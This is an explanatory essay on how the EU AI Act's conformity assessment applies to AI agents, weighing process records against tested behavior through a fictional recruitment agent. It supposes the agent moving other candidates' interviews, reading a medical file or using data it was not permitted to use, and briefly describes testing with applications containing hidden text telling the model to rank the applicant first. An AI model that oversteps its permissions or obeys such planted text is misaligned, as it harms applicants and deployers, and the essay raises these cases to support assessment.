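# Documents and demonstrated behavior in the conformity assessment of AI agents

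## What conformity assessment is, and what counts as evidence about an agent

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements for sale. European Union law has long required it for toys, machinery and medical devices. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, extends it to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

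Some of these systems are now AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps toward a goal using tools that change things outside them. An assessor can examine the provider's records of how it designs and checks an agent, or observations of what the agent did. Assessors can easily end up with a great many records and very few observations.

### How EU product law works

Most EU product law follows a pattern known as the New Legislative Framework. Legislators write only the essential requirements, in general words, and European standards bodies supply the technical content. For example, the law requires that the parts of a toy for children under three be too large to swallow or inhale. Under the toy standard, a part fails if it fits wholly inside a small cylinder of fixed dimensions. The manufacturer, or for some products an independent body, assesses the product against the requirements.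 The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim, and affixes the CE mark.

A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets one has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take it to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Manufacturers may show compliance some other way, but few want to give up this presumption.

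Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025) write in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* that the act was originally conceived as product safety legislation. It has the same parts as other legislation of that kind, with its essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15. These cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 3(20) defines conformity assessment as "the process of demonstrating whether the requirements" in those articles "relating to a high-risk AI system have been fulfilled", according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

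The term "conformity assessment" is broader outside the AI Act. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from CEN-CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, uses the general international definition, under which the requirements may relate to "a product, process, system, person or body". An assessor can therefore complete a conformity assessment without examining any product, for instance by certifying that a company manages its work in a certain way. The AI Act's wording refers to the system itself, but its requirements include organizational work, such as having a risk management system and drawing up a file, alongside the requirement that the system be accurate.

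### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. The first is for AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the laws listed in Annex I of the act, if the relevant law requires a third-party conformity assessment. The second is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment and creditworthiness scoring. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the rules to these dates.

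The example from here on is a fictional recruitment agent. A software company sells it under its own name, which makes the company the provider. The employer that uses the agent is the deployer. The agent runs on a third company's general-purpose model. It ranks 50,000 job applications a year, books interviews with the candidates it ranks highly and sends rejections to others. Software now on sale commonly does these tasks.

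The recruitment agent is high-risk by the second route. *Employment Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that the Commission's draft guidelines place tools that "score, rank or shortlist candidates" inside the category. The agent would not qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption, which covers Annex III systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for someone else's assessment, because that exemption never applies to profiling. In EU data protection law, profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's likely performance at work, which is roughly what ranking applicants involves.

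Classification depends on the intended purpose, which the act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An agent could be classified as high-risk even if its provider never considered a high-risk use such as recruitment. Under the draft guidelines, an office agent marketed for nearly any task counts as high-risk if the marketing does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough when the sales material promotes such uses.

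### What makes a system an agent

The AI Act has no legal category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover them, but calls its thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies an agent by what it does. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks and decides their order. It calls outside tools, such as databases, browsers or email, and carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one. Its actions change the state of other systems, and it checks the results and adjusts its plan.

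For example, the recruitment agent's goal might be to fill a warehouse manager's job. It reads a new application, looks up the job's requirements in the employer's database and ranks the candidate third. It then tries to book an interview, but the hiring manager's calendar is full. It might offer a date two weeks later, write to the manager, or move another candidate's interview to free the slot. Nobody at the employer approves the choice, and each option changes someone's calendar or inbox.

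The conformity assessment procedure for toys assumes that the manufacturer can say what the product does and that the product will do the same thing in the test as in the nursery. For example, a plastic wheel either fits in the test cylinder or doesn't. The hiring agent's provider can describe its goal just as clearly but may not foresee every step it takes, because the agent composes its steps while it runs. The Commission's draft guidelines ask for a description of the system's functions "leaving no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use". The description "ranks applications, books interviews, sends rejections" seems to meet that requirement, but it doesn't settle whether the agent may move another candidate's interview, which the provider may never have considered.

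There are also very many possible runs. An agent that calls one of five tools at each of ten steps has nearly ten million possible sequences of tool calls (five to the tenth power). Most are senseless and a competent agent will never produce them, but no one can list in advance the ones it will produce. The outcome also depends on the text of each application and the state of the calendar.

Nannini and colleagues find that earlier legal scholarship sees three of the act's assumptions under strain: that the product is a discrete artifact, that its risks stay the same, and that each company in the chain has a fixed role. The recruitment agent somewhat strains each one. For instance, its behavior depends partly on a model that its provider did not build. The act still covers agents, because its definition of an AI system explicitly allows for autonomy and for adaptation after release, and Nannini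 and colleagues point out that an agent satisfies every element of that definition. The difficulty is finding evidence that the provider could give an assessor to show how the agent behaves.

### Four kinds of evidence

A recruitment agent's provider might have a written plan for a review team to examine every quarter how the agent ranks men and women, along with signed minutes of each meeting. The plan proves that the provider has a procedure, and the minutes, if genuine, prove that people followed it. Neither proves that the agent ranks men and women fairly, because the team could have misread the figures, or found a problem and not fixed it. If the minutes include the figures, they contain some information about the agent, but that information comes from whoever measured the rankings and would be just as good without the meeting.

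**A design feature exists.** The agent's account in the calendar software has permission to create appointments but not to move or delete them. An engineer can confirm this in a few minutes. It is strong evidence because, if the calendar software enforces the limit, the agent cannot free a slot by moving someone else's interview for any application, including those no tester thought of. A written instruction to the model not to move interviews would be much weaker evidence, since the model may fail to follow it. Nannini and colleagues list minimizing privileges outside the model among the compliance challenges specific to agents. But the permission doesn't show how the agent will behave within its limits, where it can still book the wrong person. Some features don't limit the agent at all. A logging function, for example, shows only that there will be a record to review afterwards.

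The provider draws 1,000 past applications at random, runs them through the agent in a copy of the employer's software, and finds that the agent rejects no one who meets all the stated requirements of the job. This is direct evidence of what this version of the agent did with these applications. With no failures in 1,000 random cases, the provider can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. At 50,000 applications a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean 150 qualified applicants rejected. The bound holds only if next year's applications resemble last year's and the agent behaves in the real software as it does in the copy.

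Test results can also fail to show how an agent achieved an outcome, a limitation that matters more for agents than for most products. The act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a performance test would show that the interview took place but could miss that the agent displaced another candidate to arrange it. To catch this, the tester has to examine the agent's steps as well as the outcome.

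Six months after release, the employer's records show that the agent sent rejections to 40 people whose interviews it had already booked. This evidence comes from actual use, so no one can object that the conditions were artificial. But a first assessment takes place before release and can't include it. The act leaves its collection to post-market monitoring, the provider's duty to gather and review experience from use. Some evidence of this kind can be gathered earlier, since the act permits testing in real-world conditions before release, under a written plan and with safeguards. Evidence from use is also incomplete. The 40 rejections are visible because they conflict with the record of booked interviews. If the agent had simply ranked a good candidate too low, the employer wouldn't have noticed, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have done in the job.

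Records of procedures are process evidence, and results from tests and use are behavioral evidence. A design feature is hard to classify. Unlike the minutes of a meeting, it is a fact about the product, but it concerns what the agent can do rather than what it has done.

### Process or behavior

People who think about assurance tend to lean toward one of two positions, and both have something to them.

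One position is that an organization that looks for hazards, records its failures and repairs them offers a better guarantee than a test, because it will continue this work after the test is over. A thousand runs are a tiny sample of what an agent might do, and the most important failures may be rare or depend on a situation that arises only after release. Test results can also become outdated, because the underlying model or the software around it may change. A provider under commercial pressure can also tune its agent to the test. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* similarly state that providers of high-risk systems that evolve should anticipate such developments in their risk management.

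The other position is that process records describe an organization, while the applicant deals with the agent. Two providers could follow the same procedures, keep equally good records and still release agents that treat the same application differently, because nobody can infer a trained model's behavior from the documents that governed its development. CEN-CENELEC's report also lists testing and the certification of management systems separately, each under its own international standard. For third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems, CEN-CENELEC prefer a third standard, the one for certifying products, processes and services. This is weak support for examining the product, because the same standard also covers processes.

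Assessors who rely on procedures and those who rely on tests agree on a lot. A sound procedure for building an agent would include testing, and no one who asks for tests believes they can be complete. The two groups disagree when a provider documents excellent procedures but has little test evidence. Someone who trusts procedures would be inclined to pass the agent, which seems wrong if the question is what the agent does. Good procedures can make test results more believable, for example when the provider set the pass mark beforehand and kept the failed runs, but they can't make up for missing results.

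The argument from rare failures still holds, and more testing only partly answers it. Limiting what the agent can do is probably a better answer. Nannini and colleagues hold that a provider's foundational task is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An inventory is a document, but an assessor can check it line by line against the permissions the agent actually has. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that high-risk agents whose behavior drifts in ways no one can trace cannot currently meet the act's requirements.

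Technical standards might have settled how much of each kind of evidence is enough, but so far they do not cover demonstrated behavior. The only harmonised standard to appear by October 2026 concerns the provider's quality management system, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

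## Sorting the AI Act's requirements into procedures and results

Whether documentation can satisfy the AI Act depends on what each clause requires. Some clauses require the provider to write something down or run a procedure. Others require the system itself to have a property, which documentation cannot give it. Both kinds of requirement often appear in the same article.

The articles that matter most here are 9, 12, 14, 15 and 17. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the amendments of July 2026 point by point. They leave Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 alone and change one paragraph of Article 17. In the current text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, the main duties sort like this:

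| Clause | Duty | What can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 9(1)–(2) | Run a documented cycle of finding, estimating and treating risks | Documents, if people follow them |
| 9(5) | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level | A recorded judgment, which only results can justify |
| 9(6) | Test that the system performs consistently and meets the requirements | Test results |
| 9(8) | Set metrics and thresholds, then test against them before release | A dated document, then test results |
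| 12(1)–(2) | Build in automatic logging of relevant events | A design feature |
| 14(1) | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | A result |
| 14(4) | Enable overseers to understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Design features, and results with real overseers |
| 15(1) | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Results |
| 15(3) | Declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions | A document, which is true only if the results are |
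| 15(4) | Withstand errors and faults, including those that people and other systems cause | Results, helped by design features such as backups |
| 15(5) | Resist outsiders who try to alter the system's behavior | Results, or for some systems compliance with another law |
| 17(1) | Keep written policies and procedures on 13 subjects | Documents |

### Article 9: the risk cycle and the duty to test

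Article 9 first requires a procedure. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. It estimates these risks and those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, adds any risks found by monitoring after release, and adopts measures to address them. It repeats these steps for as long as the system is in use. For the recruitment agent, the provider might list "agent moves another candidate's interview" in its risk register with a likelihood, a severity and a countermeasure, which would show that someone had thought of the problem.

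The measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The clause does not specify who judges this, so initially the provider does. But the provider must remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and inform or train the deployer. For example, if the provider could withdraw the agent's permission to move appointments, a warning in the manual is not enough. An assessor can check the product to see whether the provider has complied.

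Whether the judgment is sound depends on how often the agent fails, which paragraphs 6 to 8 address. The provider must test the system before release to ensure that it performs consistently and complies with the requirements. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose.

### What a probabilistic threshold commits the provider to

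The act doesn't define the phrase. On any reading, the provider has to state, before it sees the results, what it will measure and the worst rate it will accept.

Suppose the provider decides that the agent may wrongly reject at most 0.5% of applicants, or 250 people a year. It tests the agent on 1,000 past applications and finds two wrongful rejections, an observed rate of 0.2%. But a worse agent could have made just two errors by luck, and at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.63%. The agent therefore passes if the limit applies to the observed rate, but fails if the provider must be 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit. With one wrongful rejection, the upper bound would have been 0.47% and the agent would have passed either way.

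The word "probabilistic" fits either reading. The stricter one makes more sense, because under the looser one a provider gains by testing very little. Ten runs without a failure give an observed failure rate of zero but are compatible with a true rate of 26%.

However, a strict test can fail an agent that is good enough. An agent with an acceptable true failure rate of 0.2% would fail the 1,000-run test about 59% of the time. With 4,000 runs, the provider could allow up to 12 failures, and the same agent would pass about 94% of the time. A provider that takes the clause seriously therefore commits to a number of runs and a level of confidence as well as a limit.

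It also needs to specify what counts as one trial. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a ten-step run without a mistake only about 90% of the time, so its accuracy could be reported as 99% or 90% depending on whether a trial is a step or a run.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method of certification, points out that neither Article 9 nor Article 15 of the AI Act specifies what form evidence of compliance must take. It proposes requiring someone to choose and record an acceptable failure rate before the system is deployed.

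The requirement to define the threshold before testing is important because a provider that saw the results first could always choose one that its agent meets. But Article 9 doesn't require the provider to file the threshold with an outside party, so the assessor has to rely on the provider's own dated record.

### Article 15: accuracy for a system that acts

Article 15(1) contains the act's clearest requirement for a result. The system must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. An inaccurate agent does not meet this requirement, even if its developers followed good procedures.

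In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of predictions that are correct. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) show that the act uses the word more broadly. In its request for standards, the Commission explains accuracy as a system's capability to do the task its designers gave it, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reaches the same reading from the act's definition of performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose.

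The broader meaning matters even for simple classifiers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app that advertises 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could score about as well by always answering "no melanoma".

Measuring accuracy as the share of correct predictions leaves out most of what an agent does. The recruitment agent's rankings resemble predictions, but its bookings and emails are actions, which can go wrong in several ways. The agent may invite the wrong candidate. It may invite the right one after opening a medical file it wasn't permitted to read. Or it may handle this candidate correctly but remove someone else's booking to make room. An accurate run would need to reach the right outcome through permitted steps and without side effects.

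An agent's measured accuracy can vary considerably with what counts as a correct run. Suppose the provider examines 1,000 runs and finds the right outcome in 970. In 30 of those 970, the agent used data it was not allowed to use, and in another 20 it displaced someone's appointment. Its accuracy is 97% on outcomes alone and 92% if the path and the side effects count.

Article 15 does not specify which accuracy figure the provider should declare. The definition of intended purpose helps somewhat, because it includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies. If the instructions state that the agent books only free slots, a run that displaces an appointment has not achieved the purpose. But the provider writes the instructions, so a company that describes its agent precisely sets itself a harder accuracy test than one that leaves the conditions vague. This creates a bad incentive to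 write vague instructions. The Commission demands an unambiguous description of a system's functions, which would discourage this, but only in draft guidelines.

Some errors also do more harm than others. A plain accuracy score gives the same weight to wrongly inviting a candidate, which takes an hour of a manager's time, as to wrongly rejecting one, who may miss out on a job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that providers face: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and where to set the threshold. Each choice involves a view about whose errors matter, and the team expects even the harmonised standard on accuracy to leave these choices largely to providers.

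Whatever the provider chooses, it must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the accuracy level that the provider tested and validated, and known circumstances that could change it. This duty produces a document, but an employer can check that document against experience, at least for errors the employer can see.

The robustness and cybersecurity requirements also call for results. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, in particular those that arise from its contact with people or other systems. Much of an agent's work involves such contact. If the calendar software times out halfway through a booking, the recruitment agent may try again and book two interviews. A tester can trigger the time-out and check whether this happens. For cybersecurity, a tester can plant applications with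 hidden text that instructs the model to rank the applicant first, and count how often it works. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) fairly criticizes the robustness provisions for setting general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. A tester who counts the double bookings therefore has no limit to compare the count with.

Some providers can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. A system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the declaration of conformity under that law covers them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates this existing rule in a recital and copies it into the AI Act to make it easier to find. The Cyber Resilience Act has requirements of its own, but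 an assessor working under the AI Act might see a declaration where Article 15 alone would have called for evidence that the agent withstands attack.

### Articles 14 and 12: what overseers can do and what the log keeps

Article 14 requires a design that lets people "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. The provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it misbehaves, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, halt the system in a safe state, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much.

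An assessor can test some of this directly. Stopping an agent is easier than making sure it stops in a safe state. If an overseer stops the recruitment agent after it has cancelled an interview and before it has booked the replacement, the candidate has no interview. A tester could interrupt runs at random steps and examine the state each one leaves behind. Overseers also can't reverse every action. They can restore a candidate's place in the ranking but can't unsend a rejection. Holding rejections in a queue for a day would help, and an assessor can confirm that design feature too.

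Awareness of over-reliance is different because it is a state of the overseer's mind. Since the clause uses the word "enabled", a lenient assessor might accept a paragraph about over-reliance in the manual. That would be hard to reconcile with the word "effectively". Only experiments with real overseers can show whether they catch the agent's errors.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. For other uses, including recruitment, the degree of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose".

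A log of final rankings and sent emails might seem appropriate for software that only ranks, but it would be close to useless for an agent because it would omit the steps in between. If the log records every tool call, someone who never watched the run can work out why an interview was moved. Asking a person to do that from the log alone would be a good test of whether it meets Article 12. Without such a log, the path and side effects of a run are very hard to measure. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can request them.

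### Article 17: the written procedures

Nearly all of Article 17's requirements concern written procedures. The provider must have a quality management system in the form of written policies, procedures and instructions on 13 subjects, from a strategy for regulatory compliance to a framework for the responsibilities of management and staff. Even the item on testing requires test procedures and how often the provider will use them, so a provider whose agent failed every test could satisfy it. However, the article's opening words do require a system that "ensures compliance".

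The amended paragraph makes the effort proportionate to the provider's size and now mentions small mid-cap companies, the category just above small and medium-sized ones. It still requires every provider to respect the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance. Another amendment lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form of quality management that was previously limited to microenterprises.

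The act's definition of conformity assessment doesn't include Article 17 among the requirements to be demonstrated, though the assessment procedures also examine it. Yet the only harmonised standard to appear so far covers this article.

### Counting controls and tests

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, tried to work out what checking all this would involve. They grouped the act's obligations under 11 requirements. Seven follow the principles of an earlier set of EU ethics guidelines, and the other four cover quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They split these into 48 smaller requirements and matched them with 66 methods of verification. Each method carries a label. A "control" is a process-based check, for example of governance or documentation, and a "test" is an empirical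 evaluation of how the system behaves. Their labels add up as follows:

| Requirement | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | 7 | 0 |
| Robustness and safety (Article 15) | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management (Article 17) | 4 | 0 |
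| Risk management (Article 9) | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 53 | 13 |

Controls outnumber tests four to one, and robustness is the only requirement with more tests than controls. Only six of the 13 tests apply to what Buscemi and colleagues call the final product, meaning the deployed system and its behavior. One of those six tracks energy use.

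The only method listed for accuracy under Article 15 is a review of whether the model's confidence scores match its performance. The question of whether the system does its job appears only under technical documentation, as validation evidence for the provider to compile. The risk management list includes one test, monitoring after release, and omits the tests against thresholds that Article 9(8) requires before release. An assessor who worked only from this list could overlook Article 9(8), the clause that most directly requires behavioral evidence.

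However, the labels are only a rough guide to the evidence. One control is to confirm that an operator can take over the system at any time, which an assessor would most obviously do by taking over. One test is to examine whether the provider carries out adversarial testing, which an assessor could do by reading a report. Relabeling such cases would move the totals in both directions.

The count also reflects where the methods came from. Buscemi and colleagues drew mainly on management standards, data protection law and an auditors' manual, and turned to the scientific literature where those did not specify a technical procedure. Management standards contain many procedures, so a list that starts from them will too. Each method counts as one, whether it is a signed quality policy or weeks of simulated attacks. The researchers call the list neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. They tried it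 on one system, which detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of Scania vehicles. That system flags suspicious traffic but doesn't plan, book or send anything, so the case doesn't show how the methods would work on an agent.

### Whether the act is a paperwork law

The AI Act requires results as well as paperwork, despite the ratio of 53 to 13. Article 16 obliges the provider to ensure that the system complies with the requirements, including those on accuracy. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the recruitment agent rejects qualified people at ten times the declared rate, its provider has broken the law, even if the provider's file is flawless and it followed every procedure in its manual.

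The act's weakness is that it requires results but lets the provider set their level. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, encountered this problem when they turned Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist. They worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a recruitment system much like the fictional one, built on another company's general-purpose model. In the checklist, they ask which metrics and probabilistic thresholds the provider has set and what its accuracy threshold is. A provider that accepts wrongful rejections of 0.5% and one that accepts 5% could both answer these questions, but at 50,000 applications a year the second would accept wrongly rejecting 2,250 more people.

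Only the word "appropriate" and the duty in Article 8 to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art separate those two answers. In *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission says it plans further guidelines on the requirements themselves and acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

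Punzi and colleagues worry more that a provider building on another company's model may not get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance. This makes the file harder to complete, and the act addresses the problem through a written agreement in which the model's supplier specifies the information and technical access it will give. Testing is less affected, because the recruitment agent's provider can run its agent 4,000 times without knowing what went into the model's training data. For agents of this kind, results may be easier to obtain than complete records, which is the opposite of what one would expect under a law based on paperwork.

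A provider can at least make its choice of level open to checking. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) accepts that the act supplies no number and derives a pass mark for robustness from three declared ones:

pass mark = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop)

The claimed level comes from the provider's technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once there is one, a harmonised standard. A provider that claims 95%, tolerates a drop of three points and faces a floor of 90% must reach 92%. The floor limits how far a provider can lower the requirement by claiming less. If no benchmark fits the agent, a provider that claims 80% with the same tolerance needs to reach only 77%.

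## Setting pass marks while the standards are unfinished

A harmonised standard could supply such a floor, but none exists yet for most of the AI Act's requirements. A provider preparing for December 2027 therefore has to choose its own pass marks and be ready to defend them.

### How a standard makes "appropriate" checkable

Home blood glucose meters show how a finished standard can define sufficient accuracy. If the law required only "appropriate" accuracy, a manufacturer and an inspector could argue indefinitely about whether a meter met the requirement. The international standard ISO 15197 requires at least 95% of a meter's readings to fall within 15% of a laboratory value, or within 15 milligrams per deciliter when glucose is low. The manufacturer still runs the test, but it no longer chooses what to measure or sets the pass mark.

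The European Commission wants standards for the AI Act to work in a similar way. In February 2026 it described its checklist for judging them to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

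The standard for glucose meters can rely on a laboratory to measure how much glucose a blood sample contains. No laboratory test can establish whether an applicant deserved an interview, so a standard for recruitment would first need someone to define a wrongful rejection.

Without a standard, a provider has the same legal duties but no presumption of conformity. Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead. If an authority questions the recruitment agent's limit of 0.5% wrongful rejections, the provider has to explain why 0.5% is appropriate, because it can't cite compliance with a standard.

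### From the first request to the postponement

The Commission requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the act entered into force. The deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, and the standards bodies missed it. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but the standards bodies missed that deadline too.

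The drafts had problems besides lateness. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found fault mainly with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the standards bodies adopted in October 2025, meant to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already working on the standards would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft could also skip the usual final vote if it passed the enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote.

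Legislators then postponed the rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. It delayed those rules by 16 months, to December 2027, and the rules for Annex I systems by a year, to August 2028. One of its recitals attributes an unexpectedly heavy compliance burden to late standards and late preparations by member states.

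In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo's main complaint is that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date doesn't fix.

The postponement is partly defensible, because missing standards were one cause of the trouble and standards take time. Without it, the recruitment agent's provider would have had to comply in August 2026 with no harmonised standard at all. But the new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are still missing. The omnibus also kept Article 15's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy, so Raposo is right that this problem remains, though a reader who thinks the act requires too little could say the same.

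The omnibus also calls on the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I. The standards bodies are to base these on the AI Act's harmonised standards, most of which they have yet to finish.

### Which standards are ready

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. Summaries date it differently because it passed through several stages. CEN-CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and had published it by the end of July, when *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it. A published standard has legal effect under the act only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission did so on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. A provider that follows EN 18286 now has a presumption of conformity for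 the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers.

*AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the most important of the other documents. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | German comment period closed 11 November 2026 |
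| Data and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | In development, October 2026 |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Out for comment during 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | In development, October 2026 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | In development, October 2026 |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In development, October 2026 |
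| Robustness (Article 15) | No listed draft names it in its title | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | In development, October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | In development, October 2026 |

The gap for robustness may be smaller than it looks, because Luxembourg's list includes only 17 of the 35 documents in preparation. An international committee is also working on methods for evaluating the accuracy of systems that process language. These might help test how the recruitment agent reads an application, but would probably not cover how it books an interview.

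The last quarter of 2026 now looks too early for the risk management standard. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was open for comment until 11 November, and the committee still has to deal with the comments. The quality management standard took about a year to go from its enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), to citation. The risk management draft dates from May 2026, so at the same pace the Commission would cite the standard around May 2027, leaving the recruitment agent's provider about seven months to apply it.

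### Why procedures came first

EN 18286, the quality management standard, may have been finished first partly by luck. The committee could build on a long tradition of quality management standards, such as ISO 9001. The standard also applies to every sector, so the committee didn't have to settle anything about recruitment or credit scoring.

However, the draft on risk management suggests that the finished standards may not set pass marks either. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers Article 9, which requires thresholds, and its chapter on testing has clauses on the test plan, tests in real-world conditions and reporting. According to its scope clause, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Even after this draft becomes a standard, a provider will still have to choose between accepting 0.5% and 5% wrongful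 rejections.

Experts from many industries can agree on how to set a limit without agreeing on the limit itself, and no single number would suit recruitment, border control and exam grading. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, also leaves the levels to the manufacturer. This works better for device makers because other standards, such as the one for glucose meters, set limits for particular products. AI providers have almost no standards of that kind. Only one of the 17 documents on Luxembourg's list names an Annex III use in its title, and it is guidance on risk management in critical digital infrastructure.

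EN 18286 may therefore have arrived early by an accident of scheduling, but its lack of limits is deliberate. Omitting limits is defensible in a general standard, but would be less so if nobody went on to write the specific standards.

### What the drafts contain on agents

No title on Luxembourg's list mentions agents, and neither does any heading in the risk management draft. Outsiders can't easily find out more, because DIN charges at least €173.40 for its edition of that draft and CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in the work.

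Some of the free sample of the risk management draft would apply to an agent. Its definition of foreseeable misuse, taken from the act, includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. Providers must also identify the characteristics of their system that relate to risk, which would clearly include the recruitment agent's permission to move appointments. But a provider could follow every heading in the draft and still count as successful a run in which the agent displaced another candidate's interview.

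The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, argued in a 2025 report that the AI Act's drafters did not have agents in mind, and that agents need specific measures, including technical controls on what they can do once deployed. One reply is that general standards will cover agents anyway, as the act itself does, and that a separate standard would arrive late and soon be outdated. Both positions seem compatible with the committee adding to its existing drafts a few requirements for systems that act, such as logging every tool call and testing for side effects.

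### Possible substitutes for the missing standards

The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organization, for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable. It cited "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. Auditors already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and some providers may hope it will fill the gap left by the unfinished standards.

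ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives. In the AI Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people outside the organization. Suppose the recruitment agent wrongly rejects 250 people who never find out. This hardly affects the provider's objectives, so a risk register about the company could list the problem as minor. Under the act, the provider's concern should be the harm to those 250 people. A certificate can still support a provider's account of how it organizes its work.

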